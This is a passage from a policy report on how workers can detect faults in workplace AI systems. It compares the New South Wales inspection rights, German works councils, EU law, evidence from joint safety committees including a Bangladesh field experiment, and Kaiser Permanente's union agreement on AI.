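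The power may never be used. The state's opposition parties have promised to repeal the changes if they win the next election, due in March 2027. National law could also overtake the Act. According to the ACTU, the national union federation, a review of Australia's model safety laws published on 19 October 2026 called for a national strategy on AI that would address work allocation, work intensity and surveillance (*Unions back major safety overhaul to keep up with new workplace risks*, 2026). If Safe Work Australia turns this into model provisions on the same subject, the New South Wales minister must review the Act against them.

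### The dispute over inspection

Unions NSW, the state's union federation, argued that hazards once visible on a factory floor may now be in code and data, so the old right to enter a workplace has to cover those too. *Shop and warehouse workers welcome new digital safety laws*, from the retail and warehouse union SDA, gives the example of technology that sets work rates people cannot sustain. Global Workplace Insider's *NSW Parliament passes Digital Work Systems Bill* (2026), written for employers, supports part of this argument. It recommends consulting workers because they often feel the effects of digital systems most directly.

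Business groups objected mainly to how much a union official might see. HRD's *NSW's digital work laws spark fierce battle over AI* reports that the Business Council of Australia warned that access could extend to internal emails, payroll and personnel files, health records and customer databases. The National Retail Association's *NSW must halt bill granting unprecedented access to business digital systems* says health and safety representatives would get this access as well as union officials, although the Act gives the new power only to permit holders.

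Greenwood gives the example of some builders who run their whole business through one online portal. An official who logs in to check how the portal allocates work might also see that an expensive concrete pour is due the next morning, or what margin the builder makes on wages, and Greenwood points out that the official can't unsee it.

The Act gives confidential information some protection. The system must be relevant to the suspected breach, and a business need not help if doing so would contravene another state or federal law, which should protect much personal data. The existing safety law also penalises officials who misuse or disclose what they learn. These safeguards look stronger for health records than for the builder's margin, because no privacy statute is likely to cover a profit figure, and a penalty for misuse applies only after the official has seen it.

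The guidelines could close much of the gap, for instance by letting the business's own staff operate the system while the official watches, or by requiring an extract limited to the relevant weeks and workers. The public consultation gives businesses a chance to argue for such limits, and Business NSW's *Heavy‑Handed AI Rules Set to Slug NSW Business* (2026) had already asked for more consultation before the vote. Leaving inspection to SafeWork NSW's own inspectors would further ease the worry about confidentiality, but the state has a limited number of inspectors, and a union official is more likely to have heard from the people who work with the system.

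Another difficulty, which got less attention, is that the developer may never have told the employer how the system works, as Cazes noted. The official might then see the roster, the settings and the past outputs, but learn nothing about why the software weighs one worker's record more heavily than another's. The outputs alone could reveal that a target is unachievable, but would be much less useful for finding out why.

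The unions' statement, carried by Medianet (2026), also cites a survey of 1,507 workers in the state in which 69% supported tougher regulation. In the Business Council's survey of 1,021 workers and voters, 75% were worried about data breaches and exposure of personal information, and only 5% thought unions should be responsible for investigating workplace technology. These results are compatible, since people can want stricter rules and still doubt that a union should enforce them.

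The Australian Institute of Health and Safety, a professional body, had a more basic objection. Its chair, Celia Antonovsky, said that a driver exhausted by an impossible target faces the same risk whether a manager or an algorithm set it, and the institute would have preferred to treat digital systems as one part of how employers design work. This is a good argument against a separate duty but a weaker one against inspection, because an official can ask a manager to explain a target but has to examine the system or its records to understand one set by software.

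### Germany's works councils

The New South Wales power can be used only once there is a suspicion, and by then a system may have been running for months. European laws put more emphasis on informing workers beforehand, although how much workers are told varies greatly from one law to another.

| Law | What it provides | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales Act | Help for union officials who inspect a system | After they suspect a breach | Very probably not yet in operation |
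| German Works Constitution Act | Documents, a paid expert, and a joint decision on technology that can monitor staff | Before introduction and during use | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(7) | Notice that a high-risk system will be used | Before use | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Details of automated monitoring and decision systems | Before use, before relevant changes and on request | Depends on each country's law |

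A German works council is a body that employees elect to represent them in their workplace, separate from any trade union. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical equipment intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides.

The courts have read "intended" broadly. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Federal Labour Court has held that the right covers any device objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. The law-firm alliance Ius Laboris estimates that 80% of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour. A sepsis alert that records how fast each nurse responds would presumably be one of them. Employers complain that the rule puts them at a disadvantage against competitors abroad.

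Because of this reading, German works councils have a say over most workplace AI, but the reason has little to do with whether the AI works. A council could hold up an accurate system that tracks staff too closely, but it would have a weaker claim over an inaccurate one that recorded nothing about them. The same section also gives councils a say in preventing accidents and protecting health at work, which covers dangers to employees but gives councils no direct power over dangers to patients or customers. A council can still ask about error rates, and an employer who needs its agreement has a reason to answer.

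Councils also have a right to information. *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a guide from another law firm, Covington, describes the employer's duty to give the council all the documents and information it needs about AI tools throughout a project. This is more useful than a single notice at the start because it can cover updates. A council can go to court if the employer withholds the material.

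Documents are of limited use to people who can't interpret them, so Germany's Works Council Modernisation Act, in force since 18 June 2021, lets a works council bring in an expert when it has to assess AI to do its job. The employer pays for the expert once the project needs a technical assessment. Digital Policy Alert's *Implementation of Works Council Modernization Act including requirements for AI use* adds that employers must also tell councils about plans for work processes that rely on AI.

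Using an expert also partly addresses the trade-secret objection. German law requires works council members and their experts to keep business secrets confidential, so an employer can show a supplier's test results to one qualified person without giving them to the whole workforce. In New South Wales, the official may have no technical training, and the Act does not provide for an expert paid by the employer.

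None of this helps employees in a workplace that has no works council.

### The EU AI Act's duty to inform

Article 26(7) requires employers to tell workers and their representatives about a high-risk system before using it. According to Covington's guide, German works councils could enforce this duty in court, and authorities could fine an employer who ignored it.

The duty covers little of what a worker needs to recognise a fault. The employer must tell people that they will be subject to the system, but the article does not require it to list the system's inputs, describe its weak points or announce later changes. It is also unclear how far the duty helps someone like Adam Hart. A nurse is plainly subject to an AI system that allocates their shifts, but when a nurse acts on a sepsis alert, the person most obviously subject to the system is the patient.

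The employer should have better information, because Article 13 requires the developer of a high-risk system to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. These instructions should contain much of what the picker or the nurse would want to know, but the Act doesn't give workers a general right to read them. A German works council could probably obtain them through its own right to documents, and letting safety representatives in other countries do the same would be a modest reform. However, neither duty applies yet.

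### The Platform Work Directive

EU law is much more specific about people who find work through an app, such as food couriers and taxi drivers. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires platforms to tell workers which data their automated monitoring and decision systems collect, the main factors in the systems' decisions and how much weight each has, and the grounds for suspending an account. Workers' representatives must get a fuller explanation before a system comes into use and before any change that affects working conditions. They can also call in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate.

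On paper, this comes closest to covering the five things a worker needs to know, apart from known limits. But it applies only to platform work, so a warehouse picker on an ordinary employment contract gets nothing from it, even if the picker's software closely resembles a platform courier's.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. It is not yet clear which states met the deadline, but several probably missed it. Szabová (2026), in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*, described progress across the EU in August as slow. The Czech government had published a draft by then, with its main provisions due to start on 1 January 2027, a month late. Germany had not published a draft by 28 September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). Three days earlier, the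 Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had asked the government for a bill. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported that Hungary had taken no steps.

The delay matters because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Until a country writes the directive into its own law, a courier there cannot use it to make a delivery company explain its app's decisions, although EU data protection law already gives couriers some rights over automated decisions.

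### Whether workers use these rights, and what they find

A right to information may go unused. Austrian law has long required a works council's consent for control systems that touch on human dignity. *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*, an older Eurofound account, reports that employees and councils made only limited use of the law on electronic surveillance, often because they lacked expertise. If they lacked the expertise for ordinary monitoring technology, the problem is likely to be worse for AI. The Austrian experience supports Germany's decision to pay for experts, though it doesn't show how often councils call on them or whether their advice is good.

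Evidence that such rights uncover faults is harder to find. In *Artificial intelligence, work, power imbalance and democracy*, Klengel and Wenckebach (2021) call joint decision-making on AI essential, but their argument, as the title suggests, is about power and democracy. Neither their paper nor the Austrian account measures how many faulty systems councils detect, or how many of those the employer would have found anyway. The New South Wales power has no track record to examine.

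The Allegheny case offers some indirect support, since access to the county's records seems to have protected individual families. But that access did not lead anyone to the glitch, and an inspection would be meant to find such faults.

Comparing workplaces with and without works councils would be a poor test of the councils' effect, because councils are more common in large firms, which also differ in the systems they buy and the technical staff they employ. A count of faults would also miss the bad systems that councils persuaded employers not to adopt.

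New South Wales might provide a better test, if the power survives the election. SafeWork NSW can issue guidelines for one class of workplace at a time, and officials cannot use the new power where no guidelines apply. If the regulator began with warehouses in some regions, researchers could compare the faults found there with those found in similar warehouses elsewhere. The minister must review the changes after about a year to assess whether their objectives and terms are still suitable and whether they have had adverse outcomes. The Act does not require the review to count inspections, the faults they found or how many of those faults employers fixed, but SafeWork NSW could collect those figures from the first inspection.

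## Joint safety committees and their effect on injuries

A worker who finds a fault in a system still needs someone in management to deal with it. Joint safety committees largely handle this for ordinary workplace hazards. Researchers have studied these committees for decades, but the powers to inspect AI systems are too new to have a record. The research is about injuries, so it can guide decisions about AI only to the extent that software faults resemble physical hazards such as missing machine guards.

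### How a committee works in Ontario

Ontario extended its committee requirement to more workplaces in 1990, according to WOHIS, and most employers with 20 or more regular workers now need a committee. The committee must have at least two members, or four if there are 50 or more workers. Workplaces with six to 19 workers usually have a single health and safety representative instead.

At least half of a committee's members must be workers without managerial duties. Their union chooses them, or their colleagues do if they have no union. The employer picks the rest from its managers. At least one member from each side must take certified training in general safety and the main hazards of that workplace, and a refresher every three years.

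The Government of Ontario describes a regular cycle of work:

1. Inspection. A worker member inspects the workplace at least once a month. If the site is too large for that, the member inspects part of it each month and all of it at least once a year.

2. Meetings. The committee meets at least every three months. The employer pays members for the meeting and for at least an hour's preparation.

3. Minutes. The committee keeps minutes, which a government inspector can read. They should include the issues raised, any recommendations and the employer's response.

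4. Recommendations. The committee writes to the employer proposing a change. If members try in good faith to agree and fail, either co-chair can send a recommendation alone.

5. Reply. The employer must answer in writing within 21 days. An employer who accepts the recommendation has to give a timetable, and one who refuses has to give reasons.

The employer can refuse any recommendation but must give its reasons in writing, and those reasons can embarrass it later if someone gets hurt. If this rule had covered Colleen Taylor's warnings about Robodebt, the department would have had to explain in writing within three weeks why it thought averaging incomes was sound.

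The Government of Ontario's *Part II administration* explains that committees also have the right to ask the employer about known hazards and about safety practices elsewhere that the employer knows of. The employer must consult the committee before certain safety tests. A worker member can attend the start of a test if the committee thinks this is necessary to ensure that the method or results are valid.

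*Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19* reviews research that found that some joint safety committees in Ontario exist only on paper and that workers may not know who represents them.

### An experiment in Bangladesh

Comparing workplaces with and without committees can be misleading, as it can with works councils. A dangerous factory may set up a committee because people keep getting hurt, which would make committees look harmful, or a careful employer may set one up as part of a wider safety effort, which would make them look more effective than they are. Random assignment avoids both problems, and one large experiment has used it.

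In 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed 1,134 garment workers. The government changed the law that July to require safety committees in factories with 50 or more workers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step towards collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then did little to enforce them. Meanwhile, 29 clothing companies and retailers, including Walmart, Gap and Target, had formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety and promised to make their suppliers comply.

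For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau worked with the Alliance to randomly choose which factories would start its committee programme first. The experiment covered 84 factories with nearly 92,000 workers. The programme began in 41 factories, and the other 43 served as a control group and joined after the study ended.

All but one of the factories already had a committee, at least on paper, so the experiment tested the effect of making existing committees function. At the start, the committee had never met in 10% of factories, and only 15% of committees had ever carried out a risk assessment. In roughly another 10% of factories, at least one worker member said that managers had offered bribes or tried to block the committee's activities.

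The Alliance trained two worker members and two management members from each committee for two days. Each committee then wrote a plan of the activities the law required. For about six months, the factory had to send evidence of each activity within days of completing it, and the Alliance checked by phone, email and sometimes in person. A factory that kept failing could lose the business of all 29 companies. The threat was credible, since the Alliance suspended 179 factories over its lifetime for breaches of its various programmes.

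Researchers visited each factory at the start, after about five months, and after nine or ten months. Four factories dropped out, leaving 80.

| Outcome, compared with control factories | At about 5 months | At 9–10 months |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with the committee law | 0.22 standard deviations higher | 0.22 higher |
| Safety index | 0.16 standard deviations higher | 0.08 higher, not statistically significant |
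| Share of workers visiting the factory clinic each day | 15–16% lower, weak evidence | Lower, not statistically significant |
| Officially recorded injuries | About 25% higher, not statistically significant | Higher, not statistically significant |

Each index combines several indicators, each scaled by how much it normally varies between factories. A rise of 0.16 means a typical indicator improved by about a sixth of that variation, a small gain.

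The change in what committees did was clearer. By the second visit, 56% of committees in the programme had carried out a risk assessment, compared with 15% in the control group. An independent assessor also found more workers in programme factories using properly guarded machines and wearing the right protective equipment. These factories did better on nearly every item on the assessor's checklist, although only one of the differences was statistically significant on its own.

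The committees had no detectable effect on building repairs, which were often expensive. They seem to have been better at getting problems fixed when the fix was cheap.

Clinic logs were available for 62 factories. In the control group, about 1.1% of the workforce visited the clinic on an average day. In a factory of 1,200 people, about the average size, the programme's effect would be a fall from roughly 13 visits a day to 11. If the committees had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance a little less than one time in ten, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

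Boudreau found no sign that factories cut wages or jobs to pay for the improvements, and the results make a productivity loss of more than about 3.5% unlikely. Workers' job satisfaction fell at first, mainly in poorly managed factories, possibly because the programme raised expectations and workers then learned that their employer would not listen. Satisfaction had recovered by the last visit.

The later safety result is hard to interpret. The estimated effect of 0.08 is statistically compatible with both zero and the earlier 0.16. The control factories had also improved, and some may have learned from sister factories in the programme or prepared for their own turn in it. The effect may have faded once the intensive checks stopped, or the control group may have caught up.

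The experiment also shows that official records can overstate what safety committees do. In 13 of the 36 factories that had joined the programme on time, the researchers found that the committee had not carried out a risk assessment, although the Alliance's records showed one. A couple of factories had falsified the record, and in a few others managers had done the assessment without the committee.

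### Why information seems to be the mechanism

A committee might make a workplace safer by passing information between workers and managers, by helping them cooperate, or by giving workers more bargaining power. Boudreau looked for signs of all three and found the best evidence for information sharing.

Committees in the programme met about twice every three months, while those in the control group met about 1.3 times. The programme committees' minutes were 22% longer, and general phrases such as "fire safety" became less prominent in them while phrases such as "risk assessment" became more prominent. Workers also seemed more likely to have raised a safety concern, although this estimate is imprecise. They were 75% more likely to report a work accident to the researchers. Clinic visits were falling, so this more plausibly reflects greater openness than a rise in accidents.

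The difference in the length of the minutes could be due to chance, and longer minutes may partly reflect the Alliance's demand for documents. Worker members did not report participating more in meetings, so managers may have done much of the extra talking. There was little evidence of greater cooperation or bargaining power across the factories as a whole, though there was some in the better-managed ones.

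Committees could also plausibly reduce injuries by telling managers about hazards, given the kinds of hazards involved. Where the injury registers gave details, nearly 70% of the injuries were to hands or fingers or were needle pricks. When a needle guard is missing, the sewing-machine operator knows, and much of the problem is that the manager doesn't know, since a manager who hears about it can usually have the guard replaced quickly and cheaply.

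### Committees that work and committees on paper

The programme's benefits were concentrated in better-managed factories. Boudreau measured management roughly, by how often managers met with workers about production before the experiment began. Compliance rose by 0.36 standard deviations in the better-managed half of factories and by 0.08 in the other half, a statistically significant difference. The safety index rose by 0.23 in the better-managed half and by 0.06 in the other, but that difference is not statistically significant.

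Less controlled studies in North America had found a similar pattern. Since 1994, Pennsylvania has offered firms with a certified joint committee a 5% discount on workers' compensation insurance. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) used compensation data from 1998 to 2005 to compare changes in injury rates between firms that joined and matched firms that had been about equally likely to join but had not. Injury rates fell no faster in the firms that joined.

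But many of those firms did not do what the programme required. Among participants that government auditors had checked, injury rates fell more in firms that complied well than in those that complied poorly, and firms that trained their committee members as required had fewer injuries. In an earlier version of the study, Liu, Burns and colleagues (2008) concluded that the committees probably prevent injuries when firms follow the rules, but that too few firms did so for the effect to appear in the overall figures.

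Lewchuk, Robb and Walters (1996), in *The Effectiveness of Bill 70 and Joint Health and Safety Committees*, studied accidents that made workers miss work in Ontario between 1976 and 1989, a period that began before the province made committees compulsory. Accident rates fell significantly where managers and workers were both somewhat sympathetic to managing safety together. Where either side resisted, compulsory committees appeared to make little difference.

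These results could mean that committees need good conditions to work, or that well-run firms become safer with or without a committee. A Pennsylvania firm that trains its committee members probably also maintains its machines. The Bangladesh experiment is less open to this objection because it compares well-managed factories in the programme with well-managed factories outside it. But good management was not randomly assigned, so some other feature of the well-managed factories may explain why the programme worked in them.

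Yassi and colleagues (2013) conducted a realist review of 31 studies to identify the conditions that make joint committees effective. Realist reviews examine how and in what circumstances something works, as well as whether it works on average. Effective committees tended to have good information and training, a suitable mix of members, support from senior managers and, above all, a clear and broad mandate backed by legislation or a union. They found little detailed evidence on how best to put this into practice and called for more experiments.

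More recent reviews have not filled the gap. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025) examined 53 reviews published since 2015, which excludes Yassi's earlier one. Its categories of intervention include training, protective equipment and safety culture, but not committees or worker representation. One of the reviews it covers, of 100 studies, found that measures aimed at a group or a whole organisation worked better than those aimed at individuals. This is mildly encouraging for committees, but does not test their effect.

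### Why recorded injuries can mislead

Few safety studies measure injuries. The Lloyd's Register Foundation notes that only three of 90 evaluations of safety training in one review measured accidents or injuries, and that none of 16 evaluations in the dairy industry did. Many instead measured what workers knew or how they felt about safety.

Studies of worker voice are also difficult because voice affects how many injuries are recorded, not only how many occur. A good committee should reduce the number of injuries but may well increase the share that is recorded, so the recorded total could rise even if actual injuries fall.

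Suppose a factory has 100 injuries a year and records half of them. A stronger committee prevents 15, and because workers are now less afraid to report, the factory records 65% of the remaining 85. Its register shows 55 injuries, up from 50, although the factory has become safer. If the factory had recorded about 59% of the remaining injuries, the count would have stayed at 50 and shown no improvement.

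Conversely, an employer can improve its injury figures by making workers afraid to report injuries. Boudreau cites a 2008 study in which Alison Morantz and Alexandre Mas examined a large retail chain that began testing workers for drugs after accidents. They found that workers report fewer injuries when they are more likely to be punished for reporting them.

Boudreau dealt with this by using three measures that depend on reporting to different degrees. An assessor's observations of the factory floor hardly depend on it. Clinic logs depend on it somewhat, because an injured worker has to decide to visit the clinic, but factories do not use them to report injuries to the government. The official injury register depends on it most.

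The results fit the theory. Observed safety improved and clinic visits fell, while recorded injuries rose slightly. The rise came from minor injuries, which are the easiest to leave out of a register. Recorded major injuries fell a little. None of these changes in recorded injuries was statistically significant. Factories with better safety checklist scores had slightly fewer clinic visits but recorded about as many injuries as the others, so the official registers were almost useless for comparing how safe the factories were.

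The clinic logs may have missed some injuries if workers who had not been wearing their new protective equipment stayed away for fear of blame. But the programme did not change the share of workers who said they would report an injury to the clinic.

Severe injuries and deaths are harder to hide, so they are a better test in industries that have enough of them. In *Coal Mine Safety*, Morantz (2013) compared union and non-union underground coal mines in the United States from 1993 to 2010. After allowing for other differences between mines, union mines had 14–32% fewer traumatic injuries, such as fractures and amputations, and 29–83% fewer deaths. They also recorded more injuries in total, so a researcher who looked only at the total would have concluded that unions made mines more dangerous.

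Morantz's estimates are observational, so union mines may have been safer for reasons that the data did not capture. The range for deaths is also very wide because deaths are rare even in coal mining, and in most workplaces they are too rare to use as a measure. In the year before Rana Plaza, labour organisations counted at least 128 deaths in Bangladesh's garment industry, which employs four to five million people. At that rate, two or three of 92,000 workers would die each year, too few to compare two groups of factories. Nobody died at work in the 84 factories during the experiment.

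The Pennsylvania result has the same problem. Its injury rates came from compensation data, so if committees made workers more willing to file claims, a real fall in injuries could have been hidden. This makes the lack of an overall effect weaker evidence against committees.

### What gives a committee weight

Employers in Ontario must respond to a safety committee's recommendations but don't have to accept them. They therefore need another reason to follow the committee's advice. In Bangladesh, that reason was the threat of losing 29 customers. The experiment there tested committees together with this threat, so it doesn't show what the same committees would have achieved without it.

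An Institute for Work & Health review, reported in its newsletter *At Work 81*, found strong evidence that government inspections reduce injuries when they end in a citation or penalty. The mere chance of an inspection was less effective. This suggests that a safety committee will have more influence if it can bring in an inspector with the power to penalize the employer. Similarly, according to *Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19*, studies in Ontario and elsewhere show that committees work best when worker members have union support, time for training and a clear way to escalate unresolved problems.

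Unions appear to make workers more likely to use the inspectorate. Aaron Sojourner and Jooyoung Yang compared American workplaces that narrowly voted to have a union with those that narrowly voted against one. Workplaces where the union wins easily differ in many ways from those where it loses badly, but the outcome of a very close vote is close to chance. According to *Health and Safety Reps in COVID-19*, they found that a narrow union win led to more enforcement of safety law, with workers' representatives taking a larger part in making complaints and in the inspections that followed.

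This is good evidence that unions increase enforcement, though it does not show how many injuries that prevented. Together with the Institute's finding about penalties, it makes it plausible that unions make workplaces safer through complaints that lead to inspections and then penalties. None of these studies covers all of those steps.

Formal representation at a higher level seems to do less. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, studied a German reform that abolished workers' right to a third of board seats in certain companies founded after August 1994. They compared these companies with slightly older ones that had to keep worker directors, and found no effect on wages. Harju, Jäger and Schoefer (2021), in *Voice at Work*, studied a 1991 Finnish law that gave workers in firms with at least 150 employees a right to representation on boards or advisory councils.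 The law raised productivity slightly but did not affect how many people quit, and any gains in job quality, including health, were small.

These studies are a reason to temper enthusiasm for worker voice, because they are well designed and found only modest effects. But a worker director in Germany deals with investment and executive pay, and has little reason to know about a missing guard on a particular machine. The safety committees in Bangladesh dealt with safety, a narrower subject that workers knew more about than senior managers did. German and Finnish workers also had unions and other representatives before these laws changed, so the board seats added less than they might have elsewhere.

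### American limits on committees without a union

A non-union American employer that copied Ontario's model could break the law. The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to dominate or support a "labor organization". The Act defines that term broadly enough to include an employee committee that exists even partly to deal with the employer about working conditions. Congress wanted to stop companies from keeping independent unions out by setting up ones they controlled.

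The National Labor Relations Board, which applies the Act, has interpreted "dealing with" as a regular pattern in which a group makes proposals and management accepts or rejects them. In 1992 the board ruled against Electromation, a non-union manufacturer that had set up committees of employees and managers to discuss matters such as pay and absenteeism. In 1993 it ruled against safety committees that had bypassed the union at a DuPont chemical plant. Congress passed a bill to loosen the rule in 1996, but President Clinton vetoed it.

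An employer can lawfully collect suggestions or hold a brainstorming session, because nobody is making proposals as a group. In 2001 the board also accepted committees at a Crown Cork & Seal plant, including one on safety, because management had given them real authority to make decisions. The legal risk is greatest for a committee that makes recommendations and waits for an answer, as Ontario's committees do.

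In practice, the rule has not prevented such committees. Liu and colleagues found that firms without unions were more likely than others to join Pennsylvania's programme, and the board acts only when someone files a charge. Still, the rule gives cautious employers a reason to avoid committees that management must reply to. It also protects workers, since a committee whose members owe their places to management may be slow to report that a system management favours is dangerous.

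### From injuries to AI faults

Several things committees do should work for AI much as they do for machines. The most useful is probably collecting scattered observations. A nurse on the night shift and another on the day shift may each see one strange sepsis alert and dismiss it. A committee that meets regularly and keeps minutes might notice that the alerts had something in common.

Committees could also make people more willing to report problems. In the better-managed Bangladeshi factories, workers became nearly twice as likely to have raised a safety concern. In the earlier illustrative figures, such an increase helps a good deal with faults any worker might notice, but not with faults nobody on site can see.

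The employer's duty to reply carries over to AI even more easily, because it requires no technical knowledge. In the Robodebt case, a deadline and a demand for reasons would have made it harder for the department to leave Taylor's question unanswered, though they would not have forced it to stop the scheme. If an employer replied that only the developer could explain the system, the committee would at least have that admission in writing.

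Monthly inspections are poorly suited to AI systems, because a committee member walking around a hospital ward can't see a faulty alert as easily as a missing guard on a factory machine. The committee would need the same records and expert help as a union official or a works council, and perhaps cases from more than one site. Ontario's minister can allow a single committee to cover several workplaces, such as a city's parks and recreation centres. A similar arrangement for hospitals that use the same alert would give members many more cases to compare.

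AI hazards may also be harder to fix. The Bangladeshi committees succeeded with guards and protective equipment but made no visible difference to expensive building work. Getting a developer to retrain a model is more like the building work. Many AI hazards can be fixed more cheaply, though, because the employer controls the rules for using the system. Adam Hart's hospital could have added an exception for kidney failure to its sepsis protocol without changing the software. Committees are likely to have more success with changes like this.

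Employers and workers may also disagree about whether there is a problem. Boudreau suggests that the demands of foreign buyers kept the factories' interests in safety fairly close to their workers' interests. A warehouse operator whose software sets a punishing pace may have bought it for that purpose. More information will not help much in that case, because the operator already knows about the pace, and the committee would need backing from a union, an inspector or a customer.

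Ontario's committees, like the New South Wales inspection power, deal with danger to workers, so their legal powers do not clearly extend to a sepsis alert that harms only patients.

Trials of such committees for AI will face the same measurement problem, because a committee that works will probably increase the number of reported faults. An employer who judges the committee by that number would punish it for succeeding. Researchers would need a record like the clinic log, which people keep for another purpose and which depends less on workers' willingness to speak up. For a sepsis alert, this could be the number of patients who move unexpectedly to intensive care, and for a benefits system, the share of decisions that officials reverse on appeal. A hospital group could then start committees in a random half of its hospitals, as the Alliance did with its factories, and compare the two halves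 on those records before extending the committees to the rest.

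## Joint committees on AI

No experiment like the one in Bangladesh has tested committees on AI, but a recent American agreement shows what one large employer was willing to grant and what it refused. Kaiser Permanente, where advice nurses objected to software that rated their tone, is a health company with 12.9 million members and more than 240,000 employees. In August 2025 it agreed to terms on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of those employees. The terms provide for a national task force and give a new role to thousands of small existing teams.

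The fullest account is Kochan, Kelly and Minster's *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026). They watched the AI talks and some of the unions' private meetings, but none of management's. Thomas Kochan, an MIT professor who has studied Kaiser's labour relations since 1997, had suggested the negotiating format to both sides and given them a framework for involving workers. Both sides could also comment on a draft of the report. This involvement is a reason to discount the report's praise for the deal somewhat, but its criticisms are probably more reliable.

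### How the two sides negotiated

Kaiser and its unions formed a partnership in 1997 after years of strikes and worsening relations. One of its first agreements protected workers from layoffs when the company restructures or brings in new technology. That agreement still applies, which may be why the AI negotiators spent little time on job losses.

Seventeen union representatives and 17 managers met six times between May and August 2025, for more than 150 hours in all. They used interest-based bargaining, in which each side explains what it needs and why before anyone argues over wording. Union members described tools that Kaiser had bought before workers could comment, and others on which it had asked for comments but not used them. Managers listened with interest and sometimes surprise, perhaps because few of them were close to clinical work. This kind of exchange seems to be what made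 safety committees useful in Bangladesh.

However, few of the managers in the room decided which technology Kaiser buys, and some union negotiators wondered who did.

### What the task force can do

*AI and Technology* (2025), a contract text between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, provides for a task force with five members from labour and five from management. The members are meant to include senior leaders and executives with experience of technology.

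The task force deals mainly with "national initiatives", projects that affect at least two of Kaiser's regional markets. It can agree to review other large projects. Either side can also raise a concern about AI, including its use in hiring, performance evaluation or discipline. The task force receives information about planned systems, discusses those already in use, helps resolve problems as systems are introduced, and makes recommendations about development, implementation, communication and training.

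The task force cannot approve, delay or stop a system. The text describes it as a "working body, not think tank or discussion forum", but the AI terms do not require Kaiser to follow its recommendations, or even to answer them by a deadline, which employers in Ontario must do. The unions keep their existing right to bargain locally over the effects of new technology, because the text states that discussion at the task force does not replace that bargaining.

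The task force's stated jobs do not include finding hazards. Members may come across faults while sorting out problems with a new system, and they must develop ways to assess whether the arrangement itself is working. But nobody has to collect reports of errors, review incidents or examine a system's past outputs. In Ontario, by contrast, a worker member of the safety committee inspects the workplace every month.

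The text lists "accelerated" implementation of AI as an outcome. Union negotiators had themselves argued that involving workers early would speed up implementation, because workers would catch design flaws before they became expensive. That is plausible, but listing faster implementation as an outcome could make it awkward to argue in the task force that a system should be switched off.

### Thousands of local teams, and no settled route upwards

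Kaiser has more than 3,500 active unit-based teams, a structure it agreed with its unions in 2005. Each team includes frontline workers, managers and often doctors from one department, who meet regularly to discuss how to improve the service and the way people work. These teams are much better placed than a national task force to notice a bad alert.

Under the AI agreement, the teams' main role is to contribute ideas. They are to receive training in innovation, and Kaiser is to improve the UBT Tracker, its database of team projects, to include early ideas as well as sponsored projects and to show trends across regions. The planned improvements refer only to opportunities for innovation. A nurse who sees a fault in an AI system can raise it with the manager on the team, but the agreement doesn't provide for telling other teams. If teams could also enter faults in the tracker, it could pool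 observations from different cities.

The teams also vary in quality. The Alliance of Health Care Unions' *Highlights of the 2026 Alliance-KP Agreement* (2026) lists new support for them, including verification and targeted plans for teams whose rating drops below level 3. Verification is useful because many Bangladeshi committees had recorded risk assessments they had never carried out.

The agreement doesn't settle how information should travel between the teams and the task force. Negotiators considered using Kaiser's regional partnership councils, but thought them too busy and too different from one another to do the job consistently. They left the question to the task force. Kochan and colleagues see this as a source of uncertainty, and cite research on other organisations in which intermediate bodies were critical to keeping ideas coming from staff.

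The gap probably matters more for hazards than for ideas. If a suggestion for a new scheduling tool gets lost, the department carries on as before, but a lost warning about a faulty tool leaves every other department that uses it exposed, and the people there may have no reason to suspect a problem.

Another gap is that many of Kaiser's AI systems will affect workers in the Coalition of Kaiser Permanente Unions, which bargains separately. The negotiators discussed whether to include the Coalition's leaders in the task force but did not decide.

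### What the unions asked for and did not get

The longest argument was over when workers should become involved. Union negotiators wanted them involved "at inception", meaning when Kaiser defines the problem it wants technology to solve. Managers often agreed in principle that early involvement was useful, but some thought the earliest realistic point was the start of planning for implementation. By then, Kaiser may already have chosen the product.

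Managers raised practical difficulties. Some information was confidential, union representatives were busy, and different parts of Kaiser made their own decisions about technology. One manager warned that a promise to involve workers at inception would lead to grievances, because ideas and pilots start in many places and people would disagree about when a project had begun. The objection to the word "inception" is fair, but the contract could have used an event with a date, such as the first request for bids or the first test on real patients.

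The final text provides for employee input throughout the technology's "lifecycle", which "may include" identifying the problem and designing a solution. A union would find it hard to prove a breach of this provision.

Once a system is in use, an employer can still respond to a hazard by training staff or changing the protocol around the system. But a hospital that wants a developer to share its test results or add kidney failure to a model's inputs has more bargaining power before it signs the contract.

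Union negotiators also suggested that labour representatives join Kaiser's existing technology committees. Management objected that those committees handle financial and confidential matters and that their work requires specialised knowledge. Both sides accepted that seats on the committees would not by themselves get workers involved early enough. The unions therefore got a new body alongside the committees that make the decisions. Germany's confidentiality rules and paid experts for works councils are another way to address management's concerns.

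Labour members repeatedly asked for an inventory of the AI tools in use at Kaiser, including AI built into other software. Managers repeatedly replied that this might not be feasible. Kochan and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to Kaiser's decentralised purchasing and note that few IT staff took part in the talks. The task force is to discuss current technology, but the agreement does not require an inventory.

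The refusal over the inventory may hinder hazard detection the most. If one hospital finds a fault in a tool, Kaiser needs to know which of its other hospitals use it before it can warn them.

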